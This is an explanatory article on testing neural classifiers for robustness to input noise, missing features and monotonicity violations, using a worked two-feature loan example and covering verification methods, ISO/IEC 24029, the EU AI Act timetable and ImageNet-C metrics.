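# Robustness testing of neural classifiers to input noise, missing features and monotonicity violations

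## What a classifier is and what the three tests ask

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam for an email, or approve or refuse for a loan application. To train a neural classifier, a computer adjusts many numbers, called weights, until the function reproduces the labels of known examples reasonably well, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. Engineers use neural classifiers in malware detectors, medical software and self-driving cars, where inputs are often messier than the training examples.

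Robustness testing means altering the inputs of a trained classifier and recording how the output changes. By the definition in the ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), an AI system is robust if it keeps performing equally well whatever the circumstances. No tester can try all circumstances, so in practice a robustness claim has to be limited to a particular kind of change, up to a particular size. Three kinds come up in almost any application: a value is slightly wrong, a value is missing, or a value moves in a direction that should only improve the result.

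### From features to a label

A classifier works on a list of numbers, its features. For a photograph these are the brightnesses of the pixels; for a loan applicant they might be income and debt. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a textbook, describes a neural network as a graph of small operations, mostly of two sorts. An affine operation multiplies its inputs by constants, adds the results and perhaps adds one more constant. An activation function then bends the outcome. The most popular one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

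ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

The unit outputs zero if its input is negative and returns the input unchanged if it is positive, so it is off below zero and on above it.

The switch makes the network piecewise linear, which means its function is made of flat pieces joined where some unit turns on or off. Without it, stacking layers would add nothing, because an affine function of an affine function is still affine. Enough such units can approximate any continuous function. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the depth and width of the network, as *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out, and this is the main reason why proofs about large networks are hard.

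The last layer of a classifier computes scores, the numbers used to choose a label. With many labels, each label has its own score, and the classifier chooses the label with the highest one. With two labels, a single score and a threshold are enough. The classifier chooses one label if the score is above the threshold and the other if it is at or below it.

A loan classifier small enough to check with a pencil will serve as the running example. It has two features, income *a* and debt *b*, both standardised, which means that someone has subtracted the average of the training applicants and divided by their standard deviation. Zero is then the average applicant, and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The score is

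s = 2·ReLU(a) − 3·ReLU(a − 1) − b

and the classifier approves the loan when s > 0.5. The last term does not look like a ReLU, but any number is the difference of two of them: −b = ReLU(−b) − ReLU(b). (If b is positive, the first unit is off and the second contributes −b; if b is negative, it is the other way round.) Written out in full, the score is the output of a network with four hidden units, the units that sit between input and output:

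s = 2·ReLU(a) − 3·ReLU(a − 1) + ReLU(−b) − ReLU(b)

Take an applicant with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, somewhat above average in both income and debt.

| Hidden unit | Value | Weight in the score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a) | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| ReLU(a − 1) | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| ReLU(−b) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(b) | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |

The contributions add up to 1.0, which is above 0.5, so the classifier approves.

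A network with two outputs, s for approval and a constant 0.5 for refusal, would make the same decision. Many classifiers then apply softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the outputs are positive and sum to 1. Here 1.0 and 0.5 become about 0.62 and 0.38, and the label stays the same because the order does.

The threshold discards much of the information in the score. Scores of 0.51 and 5 both mean approval, but a tiny change can reverse the first decision. A score can also change a lot without changing the decision.

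### What held-out accuracy leaves open

Developers usually check a trained classifier by measuring its accuracy on held-out data. They set aside some labelled examples at random before training, run the trained classifier on them and count the correct labels. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this accuracy indicates average performance on future data from the same distribution as the training data. But altered inputs generally follow a different distribution, and good average performance does not guarantee good performance on any single applicant.

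A plot of the held-out loan applicants could show each one as a dot, with income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical axis. Accuracy measures how often the classifier labels these dots correctly. If a mistyped debt moves an applicant to an empty part of the plot, the classifier still returns a label, but nobody has checked whether labels there are correct.

In the same study, D'Amour and colleagues trained one image classifier, a ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They used the same data and code each time and changed only the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes things like the starting weights. On clean test images the 50 networks had nearly the same accuracy, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then tested them on artificially corrupted versions of the photographs,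 at the highest severity. Mean accuracy fell to 60.7% with altered brightness, 19.7% with pixelation and 9.1% with altered contrast. Accuracy also varied more between networks on the pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times the figure for clean images. Clean accuracy did not predict which networks would do better on the corrupted images, since the confidence intervals for all the correlations included zero.

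The fifty networks' clean accuracies differed by only a fraction of a point, too little to predict much, so the experiment does not show that accuracy and robustness are unrelated across different designs. A larger network in the same study did better on both, scoring 86.2% on clean images and 55.5% on pixelated ones. But the clean score would not have helped a developer choose among networks produced by the same training procedure.

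### The three questions

**Does noise change the label?** Inputs can be slightly wrong because applicants round their income or sensors drift, and the classifier should return the same label despite these small errors. Albarghouthi illustrates this with a handwritten 7, shown once with the brightness turned up and once with a stray dot in the corner. A person still reads a 7 in both images, and the classifier should too. A precise version of the requirement limits how much the input may change (for example, every pixel stays within 0.1 of the original, on a scale from 0 to 1) and says that the label must stay the same. A counterexample is an input within that limit that gets a different label.

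That requirement compares two outputs of the same function without checking whether either is right, so a classifier that approves every applicant would satisfy it perfectly. For this reason, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for robustness to random noise, counts only the inputs that a network classifies correctly without noise. It does not treat keeping a wrong label under noise as meaningful robustness.

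**Does the label stay the same when a feature is missing?** Suppose the lender has no record of the applicant's debt. The formula needs a number for *b*, so software has to fill one in before the network can run. An obvious choice is the training mean, which is 0 for a standardised feature and amounts to assuming average debt. The test therefore always evaluates the network together with the method used to fill in the value. The reason the value is missing also matters, because people with large debts may choose to leave the field blank.

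Removals differ from noise in that a tester can list them all. With two features, there are only three possible removals (income, debt, or both), so for a given applicant and a fixed filler, trying all three shows whether any removal changes the decision. With 30 features there are more than a billion combinations, and the tester has to choose which to try.

**Does the score move the right way when a feature moves?** More income, with debt unchanged, should never count against an applicant. This property is called monotonicity. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, note that it helps people justify decisions, for example by explaining that an applicant gets a larger loan because she earns more. The question concerns the score as well as the label, since a score can move the wrong way for a long stretch before it crosses the threshold and changes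 the label. Unlike noise, which is a slight error in a value, the change in a feature can be large and real, such as a doubling of income.

Models that perform well can still fail the monotonicity test. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 85,432 patients treated for prostate cancer to predict survival ten years after treatment. Clinicians expect that a higher cancer stage, all else equal, never improves the outlook. A neural network and a model built from decision trees both violated this expectation, in different ways, although they had learned from the same data. Constraining a tree model to meet the clinicians' expectations did not hurt its performance, so a model that meets them and one that doesn't can perform equally well on held-out patients.

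### An estimate, a counterexample or a guarantee

A tester can investigate each of these questions by random testing, worst-case search or proof, and the three methods justify different conclusions.

A random test draws perturbations (changes made to the input for the test) from a stated distribution, runs the classifier on each and counts how often the label changes. The result is an estimate, for instance that noise of a certain strength changes the label about 3% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that most practical applications need this kind of estimate, because it is often enough to keep the risk of a wrong label below an acceptable level rather than at zero. The estimate has sampling error and holds only for the distribution the tester chose. The test is also likely to miss rare failures. If one perturbation in 100,000 flips the label,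 1,000 random draws have a 99% chance of finding none that do.

A worst-case search looks for a single failure within a stated set of perturbations, regardless of how often failures occur. For neural networks, it usually follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input does the most damage. A counterexample proves that the property is false, and anyone can confirm it by running the classifier on the inputs in question. Failing to find one does not prove that the property holds, because a different or longer search might still find one.

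Random sampling and worst-case search can give very different results for the same network. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, that labelled 94.85% of clean test images correctly. Under random noise, those images kept their correct label 97.64% of the time on average at the smallest of four strengths and 47.07% at the largest. Under a strong worst-case search, accuracy was 0.0%. Both results are sound, since failures can be rare among random perturbations and still exist around practically every image. Improving one figure does not necessarily improve the other. Training the same network on noisy images raised the 47.07% to 70.48%, but accuracy under the strongest attacks stayed at or near zero.

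A proof uses the classifier's formula to cover all of the infinitely many perturbations in the stated set. In the loan classifier, for example, the four units switch on or off only at a = 0, a = 1 and b = 0. These three lines divide applicants into six regions: income below 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1, each with debt below or above 0. Within each region the score is a flat plane, so its lowest value over any rectangle inside the region is at a corner. To find out whether the score can fall to 0.5 or below anywhere in a given rectangle, it is enough to cut the rectangle along the region boundaries and compute the score at the corners of each part.

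Realistic networks have far too many regions for this. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an early solver that handles the on-off switches directly, and used it to prove properties of a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. In theory, such a solver can always settle the question for a ReLU network. But the problem is NP-complete (*Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, 2020), so no known method is sure to finish in a manageable time as networks grow. An attempted proof can therefore end in a guarantee, a counterexample, or no answer when the time runs out. Faster methods that use approximations may also return "unknown".

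*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a leading tool ran out of time on six image classifiers trained to make such proofs possible. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the tool gave no answer on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks, about 5%. On one of the networks, with 83.54% clean accuracy, it proved for 66.04% of the test images that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel could make the correct label wrong, and it timed out on 6.58%. Results may well be worse for networks that were not trained this way.

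The competition also included problems with planted counterexamples that gradient-based search has trouble finding. If a search found no counterexample in one of these problems, that would be very weak evidence that none exists.

Even a "guarantee" can be wrong, because the tools are software and contain bugs. Of the 13 entrants, eight returned at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. One early-stage tool returned 955 such answers, and the winner returned one. Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many proof methods assume exact real numbers, but a running network rounds at every step, so an input extremely close to the threshold can land on different sides of it depending on the software. Ladner and colleagues fixed one software version to make such cases reproducible, and they accept that no rule removes the problem entirely.

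A guarantee covers only the set of inputs specified for it. For example, a proof about small errors in a recorded debt does not cover a missing debt record. Albarghouthi agrees with those who think choosing the right property to prove is harder than proving it.

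## Deciding what the classifier must withstand

Nobody can test the requirement "small errors in the input must not change the decision" until someone specifies which errors, how small, and how many changed decisions are too many. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, divide this work into two questions: what must stay stable, and under which changes. The answers depend on the use as much as on the network. A lender whose staff recheck every refusal can tolerate more wrong refusals than one whose website rejects applicants automatically, even if both run the same classifier.

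### How large the errors really are

The debt feature in the loan classifier has a mean of €12,000 and a standard deviation of €8,000 across the training applicants. (All euro amounts in this example are hypothetical.) Each applicant's debt comes from a credit bureau, which rounds it to the nearest €1,000. The rounding error is equally likely to be anything from −€500 to +€500, so its standard deviation is 1,000/√12, or about €289. Dividing by €8,000 gives about 0.036 in the standardised units that the network uses.

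The bureau's figure may also be several weeks old, and no formula gives the size of that error. The lender has to take a sample of past applications, find out what people owed on the day they applied, and compare. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of €1,200, or 0.15. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

√(289² + 1,200²) ≈ 1,234, and 1,234 / 8,000 ≈ 0.154

So rounding hardly matters. A tester who included rounding but not delay would test the classifier with less than a quarter of the real noise.

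The size of the error can also depend on the value itself. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks*, give every input its own probability distribution of perturbations, because a temperature sensor may be noisier at some temperatures than at others, and a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100. In the loan example, the bureau might round debts over €30,000 to the nearest €5,000, which makes the rounding error five times as large for those applicants. Debt also can't be negative, and zero debt is b = −1.5 on the standardised scale, so a test that shifts b to −2 tests an impossible applicant. Scher and Trügler accept that this modelling takes expert knowledge of each application, and that real errors may still differ from the modelled ones.

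Perturbations that are easy to generate may not resemble the errors in real inputs. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, illustrates its non-binding guide to robustness with a classifier that detects false complaints. The example test takes equal numbers of true and false complaints and randomly changes 5% of the words, using a general Spanish vocabulary. This is easy to run, but people who write complaints misspell words, leave things out and repeat themselves rather than insert random words from a dictionary. A classifier could pass this test and still fail on ordinary spelling mistakes.

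ISO's (2025) draft standard on statistical robustness tests recommends starting from the conditions of use and breaking them down (for a self-driving car, into weather, lighting and road conditions). It also describes starting from failures recorded in the field. A tester needs both approaches because a list based only on conditions of use will probably miss something.

### Features that fail together

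Knowing where each feature comes from helps a tester decide which combinations of missing values to test. Suppose a larger version of the loan classifier has 30 features from five sources, such as the application form, the credit bureau and the lender's own account records. When the connection to the bureau goes down, all the features it supplies go missing at once. Five sources can fail in only 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations, so a tester can run all of them. Applicants also leave single fields blank, so the tests should also include removing each of the 30 features on its own, for a total of about 60 tests per applicant. The tester can check the lender's logs for other combinations that occur often enough to add.

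The ISO draft allows for systems that detect a problem and hand control to a person, so the classifier doesn't have to cope with every gap by itself. The tester then measures how reliably the system detects the problem. For instance, a lender could decide that staff will handle every application that arrives during a bureau outage. The requirement would then be that no such application gets an automatic decision.

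### Which way a feature should push the score

A lender can measure noise and count missing values, but it can't determine from the training data whether a feature should raise or lower the score. The data sometimes suggest the wrong direction.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.) Then a system that learns readable rules produced the rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia.

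The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than the rest. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would take away the treatment that had produced the pattern. Measuring accuracy on held-out patients could not have exposed this problem, because those patients had received the same treatment and the rule predicted their outcomes correctly. The project chose logistic regression for use on patients because nobody could tell what else the neural networks had learned.

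The records show how patients with asthma fare with intensive care, but the hospital needs to know how they would fare without it. The rule that asthma must never lower the predicted risk is therefore a judgement about the disease and the purpose of the prediction.

The main reason to impose the clinicians' direction is that sending a high-risk patient home can kill them, while admitting a low-risk one wastes a bed. It may also be possible to impose the constraint without reducing performance, as Vallon and colleagues found for prostate cancer.

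However, the constraint makes the forecast worse if a hospital wants to predict deaths under its present standard of care, for example to plan staffing, because patients with asthma really do have a lower risk under that care. Clinicians can also be wrong about the direction of an effect, or right on average but wrong for some combination of conditions. Finally, constraining one feature leaves the others free, so if the records also show who uses an inhaler, the network can learn the same misleading pattern from that.

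Perhaps the most serious problem is that a constraint can't supply the missing information. Suppose 1,000 patients with asthma have a death rate of 5%, and 9,000 others have a death rate of 11%. With asthma as the only feature, an unconstrained model predicts exactly those rates. A model that may not give asthma the lower risk does best by giving everyone the pooled rate:

(50 + 990) / 10,000 = 10.4%

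The model now passes a monotonicity test, but the risk for a patient with asthma who stays at home might be 20% or more, and there is no way to tell from these data. The constraint still seems right for a model used to decide who gets treatment, because predicting 10.4% is a less dangerous error than predicting 5%. Sending every patient with asthma to a doctor regardless of the score would be even safer.

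Credit lenders treat the direction of an input's effect as a rule. A risk score must never fall when an applicant's exposure rises, for example through a larger balance or a longer delay in payment. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, calls this constraint "normative rather than statistical" and considers a model that breaks it inadmissible however accurate it is. The rule has to hold for every possible input, so a low average rate of violations is not enough. It is this strict because supervisors expect a bank to show that its models are conceptually sound and to explain them to people who challenge them. Tan also reads two American guidance documents, SR 11-7 and OCC 2011-12, as making monotonicity a governance requirement. That reading is probably too strong, because the same paper elsewhere describes monotonicity only as a standard way to meet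 the supervisors' expectations.

American lenders have a further practical reason to check for monotonicity violations. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give a refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal, either at the time or on request. If a classifier scores applicants lower as their income rises, the lender might have to cite high income as a reason, which would be hard to defend.

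The rule excludes useful information. Tan notes that the months since a borrower's last missed payment and the recent change in a balance are not monotone in exposure, so they can't enter the score. Some features have no agreed direction. A large number of credit cards might indicate heavy borrowing or a long record of repaying on time. A tester should leave such features off the monotonicity list, since a "violation" would have no clear meaning.

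### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark is the largest loss that the people responsible will accept. A single accuracy figure is usually a poor way to state it, because some errors are worse than others. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept false alarms.

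Suppose the lender handles 10,000 applications a month, loses €3,000 on each wrong approval and forgoes €300 of profit on each wrong refusal. If noise lowers accuracy by one percentage point, the classifier makes 100 more wrong decisions a month, which may cost the lender from €30,000 to €300,000. A lender willing to lose €60,000 a month to noise, half of it from each type of error, can accept 10 extra wrong approvals and 100 extra wrong refusals. These figures leave out the harm a wrong refusal does to the applicant, which is a good reason not to base the limits on the lender's losses alone.

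A short requirements sheet for the two-feature classifier could then look like this:

| Test | Change to the input | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Error in debt with standard deviation 0.154, never taking b below −1.5 | At most 10 more wrong approvals and 100 more wrong refusals per 10,000 applications |
| Missing value | No debt figure because of a bureau outage | No automatic decisions; staff take over |
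| Direction | Higher income with debt fixed, or lower debt with income fixed | The score never falls, for any applicant the lender accepts |

The time to write this sheet is before anyone has seen a result. Afterwards, a loss of 150 applications starts to look tolerable simply because it is the network's actual loss. The ISO draft requires a pass mark, with a written justification, before the assessment. However, it lets developers who set none at the outset choose one during development, using a baseline performance evaluation. That makes it easier to settle on a figure the network already meets.

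The sheet also needs any combinations of changes that matter. The ISO draft calls for testing each perturbation separately, where possible, and for testing "meaningful combinations", which the tester has to identify. Noise in the debt figure during a bureau outage is not a meaningful combination, because the outage leaves no debt figure. Noise in income during an outage would be meaningful, but the lender already hands those cases to staff.

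### What the AI Act requires

In the European Union, the AI Act makes robustness a legal duty for high-risk systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness among these, so the loan classifier would be covered. *Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which its makers may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A separate paragraph covers attacks, including inputs designed to cause mistakes. Tests with random noise and missing values relate mainly to the requirement on errors and faults, while worst-case search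 relates mainly to the one on attacks. The article does not mention monotonicity.

It also doesn't define "appropriate". Tamponi and colleagues point out that it contains no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. Article 8, which EdLaw's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, ties compliance to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, but providers choose these themselves.

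These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are late standards and the late establishment of national authorities. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For some products, the Commission may limit the robustness duty where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

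The European standard on robustness is among those running late. In December 2025, AESIA expected a draft numbered prEN 18229-2 to cover both accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed that number under transparency and had no entry for robustness. Dansk Standard's *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported progress that month on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and other subjects, but not on robustness. DIN, the German standards body, shows in its entry for Part 5 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* that a separate robustness project, EN 18229-5, began on 4 August 2026. That left 16 months until the first deadline, which looks tight for a standard with no listed draft.

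### The three parts of ISO/IEC 24029

The international series on the robustness of neural networks is further along. Part 1 (ISO, 2021), a technical report, surveys existing assessment methods. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which aim to prove properties of a network. The tester first describes the domain, meaning the set of inputs the network is for, and then states a property that should hold over it. For a classifier this will usually be stability, which means that the output stays the same when the input changes. In one example, every image made by rotating a photograph of a car by up to 5 degrees must still get the label "car". The standard explains how to state and check such a property, but whether 5 degrees is the right limit depends on how the camera is mounted.

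Part 3, on statistical methods, is closest to the tests in the requirements sheet, but it is still a draft. Voting on ISO's draft closed on 28 April 2026. In June ISO still listed it as under development, and there is no sign of publication since. The draft lets a tester set the pass mark as a maximum drop in performance, a maximum share of failed test cases, or a maximum probability of failure. It also includes a test of direction, in which adding a positive phrase to a text should not reduce a classifier's confidence that the text is positive by more than a set threshold. The draft recommends rechecking a network after moving it to hardware with different arithmetic.

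ISO does not set a number for any of these pass marks. Under the draft, a system counts as robust if its loss is below the threshold its developers chose. If they choose 30 percentage points, a classifier passes with a loss of 29. The only constraint is that they must justify their choice in writing, so readers of such a test report should look at that justification before the result.

Leaving the number open is defensible, because a loss that is harmless in a film recommender could be fatal in an insulin pump. As a compromise, Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared terms and principles, more specific standards for each field, and a public repository where providers can add methods and lessons. A field-specific standard for credit could at least tell lenders which errors to measure and which monotonic directions to require, but someone would still have to decide how many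 wrong refusals are acceptable.

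## Adding noise to inputs and measuring the loss of accuracy

Once the requirements sheet states how large the errors are, a tester can measure the classifier's accuracy on clean inputs, add noise to the same inputs, measure again and subtract the second accuracy from the first. Most mistakes happen while making the noisy inputs or summarising the results.

### Noise for images

Tests of image classifiers mostly use three kinds of noise. In the formulas below, x is the brightness of a pixel in one colour channel, from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). "Clip" means to set results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

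Gaussian noise, which cameras produce in low light, adds a random number n to every value. The number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ:

x′ = clip(x + n)

Shot noise occurs because light arrives in separate photons. If a pixel should receive c·x photons on average, the number that actually arrive follows a Poisson distribution:

x′ = clip(Poisson(c·x) / c)

Its standard deviation before clipping is √(x/c), so bright pixels get more noise than dark ones and black pixels get none. A smaller c means fewer photons and stronger noise.

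Impulse noise imitates bit errors. It sets a value to 0 with probability p/2, to 1 with probability p/2, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

A single strength is rarely enough, because a classifier may cope with mild noise and collapse under slightly more. Testers therefore use a severity ladder, a fixed series of increasing strengths. The best-known one comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, who applied it to the ImageNet photographs. The software library yamle includes an adapted version of their code, with these settings:

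| Noise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian σ, images over 64 pixels wide | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian σ, images up to 32 pixels wide | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Shot c, images over 64 pixels wide | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse p, images over 64 pixels wide | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Severity 5 noise for a small image is weaker than severity 2 noise for a large one. If a test report gives only the severity level, without σ, c or p, readers can't tell how much noise the tester added.

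Clipping also changes the noise. With σ = 0.38, half of the draws for a black pixel are negative and become 0, while the positive draws are kept. This raises the pixel's average value to about 0.15, so a black background becomes dark grey as well as grainy. For a mid-grey pixel, the average stays at 0.5, but clipping reduces the standard deviation from 0.38 to about 0.32.

The order of the steps matters for a similar reason. Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, scale each image to the range from 0 to 1, add the noise, clip, round to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file, and then normalise the values for the network. The position of resizing in this order also matters. Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026), in *uTHCD-C*, a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, add noise to images 64 pixels wide and then enlarge them to 224, which turns each noisy pixel into a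 blotch about 3.5 pixels across. Shrinking an image after adding noise weakens the noise, because it averages neighbouring pixels. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, calculate that shrinking from 384 to 224 pixels, with proper smoothing, leaves about 34% of the noise energy per pixel. If the real noise comes from the camera's sensor, the tester should add noise before any resizing.

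Every random draw should start from a recorded seed. Preethi and colleagues tie the seed to the image number, so all the networks they compare receive the same noisy images and none benefits from easier noise. However, one noisy copy is weak evidence about any particular image, which may keep its label by luck. Repeating the test with several seeds shows how much the result depends on the draw. A more precise estimate needs more repetitions.

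### Noise for tables

Columns in a table have no common scale. An error of 1 is huge for a number of children and negligible for an income in euros. The usual solution is to scale the noise for each feature *j* to its standard deviation σⱼ in the training data:

x′ⱼ = xⱼ + n, where n has mean 0 and standard deviation k·σⱼ

The factor k sets the severity of the noise. In *FlagGAM*, Zhao and Welsch (2026) use k = 0.5 to test their own rule-based model against six established ones on data about heart disease, census incomes and bank marketing. They split each dataset at random 1,000 times, trained every model on clean data, and then added noise to 25% or 50% of the numerical entries in the test set, leaving the categorical features unchanged. The comparison is paired because all models received the same noisy test set within each split, so their drops in score from clean to noisy data can be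 compared directly.

With noise in half of the numerical entries, AUC fell by an average of 0.023 for FlagGAM, 0.036 for XGBoost (a widely used model built from decision trees) and 0.055 for a random forest, which is also tree-based. XGBoost had higher clean scores than FlagGAM, and it stays ahead on all three datasets after subtracting each model's drop, with 0.865 against 0.850 on heart disease, 0.903 against 0.896 on incomes and 0.781 against 0.777 on marketing. A smaller drop alone is therefore not a good reason to choose FlagGAM, and Zhao and Welsch warn that the smallest drop doesn't always go with the highest score. None of the models was a neural network, but the procedure works for any classifier.

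Half a standard deviation is only a convention. For the loan classifier, the measured error in the debt figure was 0.154 standard deviations, so k = 0.5 would be more than three times too strong. A better test uses several noise levels, including the measured error. The applicant with a score of 1.0 loses the loan if noise raises the recorded debt by 0.5 or more. This practically never happens at half the measured error, but it happens in about 0.06% of draws at the measured error, 5% at twice that level and 21% at four times. The higher levels are still useful because they show how much margin there is if the credit bureau's data get worse.

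After adding noise, the tester has to adjust the values so that they describe a possible applicant. This includes rounding counts, which can remove most of the noise. If the number of dependants has a standard deviation of 1.1, noise with k = 0.5 rounds to no change in about 64% of draws, even before accounting for negative counts. The tester also has to recompute features that depend on other features, or the debt-to-income ratio will no longer match the noisy debt.

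Testers can easily overlook the choice of how to handle noisy values that fall outside a feature's valid range. Suppose an applicant has no debt and the noise has a standard deviation of €1,234. Clipping negative debts to zero makes the average recorded debt about €490, while redrawing until the debt is positive makes it about €980. Neither method is correct in general, but clipping makes more sense if the bureau usually records zero debt as exactly zero.

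Gaussian noise is unsuitable for categorical features. A network typically receives a category as a group of columns, with a 1 in the column for the applicant's category and a 0 in the others (one-hot encoding). Adding Gaussian noise could produce values such as 0.93 for employed and 0.12 for retired, which don't correspond to any possible applicant. The sensible alternative is to swap the category for another one with a stated probability, preferably based on how often staff or applicants confuse the two.

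Invalid rows can ruin a result, as Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) found in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. Their tool, AURORA, searches for damaging changes instead of drawing random ones, but its plausibility rules suit random noise just as well. It rounds features that must be whole numbers, and in each one-hot group it sets the highest value to 1 and the others to 0. A row is invalid if a category column contains anything except 0 or 1, or if a group has several active columns or none. AURORA also measures how far the altered rows have moved and discounts the result if this distance exceeds a threshold:

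T = 2C + the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical features

Here C is the number of categorical features, each of which counts double because changing a category alters two columns. A result at distance T or less keeps its full weight. The weight falls to 0.1 at distance 2T and then approaches zero.

Silva and colleagues tried this on a tree-based detector of network intrusions with two numerical and two categorical features. Without constraints, one search method changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 in some category columns. The distance was 147.22, above the threshold of 4.03, so the result gets a weight of about 0.0014, which reduces the 81.8% to 0.12%. With constraints, the same method changed 42.9% of the predictions, and this figure needed no discount.

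The constrained figure is the only useful one of the three. Discounting impossible rows prevents false alarms, but it can also make a weak classifier look safe. In the worst case, the detector scored 73 out of 100 for robustness under the unconstrained searches and 13 under the searches suited to tables. The threshold is also generous, because the two categorical features account for 4 of the 4.03, so a record can change both its protocol and connection state and still count as realistic.

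### ImageNet-C and its metrics

Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the set. The four groups of corruption are noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital effects (such as pixelation). The stored images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the noise images contain a little compression damage.

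Some corruptions are much harder than others, and a plain average of the error rates would depend heavily on the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a reference network, AlexNet. If Eₛ is the classifier's error rate at severity s and Rₛ is the reference's, the corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + … + E₅) / (R₁ + … + R₅)

The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A score of 100% means the classifier makes as many errors as AlexNet, and lower is better.

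A classifier can get a good corruption error simply because it makes few errors on clean images. The relative corruption error counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

relative CE = Σ(Eₛ − E_clean) / Σ(Rₛ − R_clean)

An example with three severities shows how much the two can differ. The classifier has a clean error of 10%, and the reference classifier has a clean error of 40%.

| Severity | Classifier's error | Added by noise | Reference's error | Added by noise |
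|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | 30% | 20 | 60% | 20 |
| 3 | 40% | 30 | 70% | 30 |
| Sum | 90 | 60 | 180 | 60 |

The corruption error is 90/180 = 50%, and the relative corruption error is 60/60 = 100%. The classifier makes half as many errors as the reference, but noise raises both error rates by the same amount. Hendrycks and Dietterich print the relative formula without brackets around the differences, so a programmer could subtract the clean error once from the total instead of once at each severity, which would give 80/140 = 57%.

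Real networks showed the same pattern. ResNet-50, which is newer and more accurate than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7% and a mean relative corruption error of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two designs and that the lower mCE came mostly from better clean accuracy.

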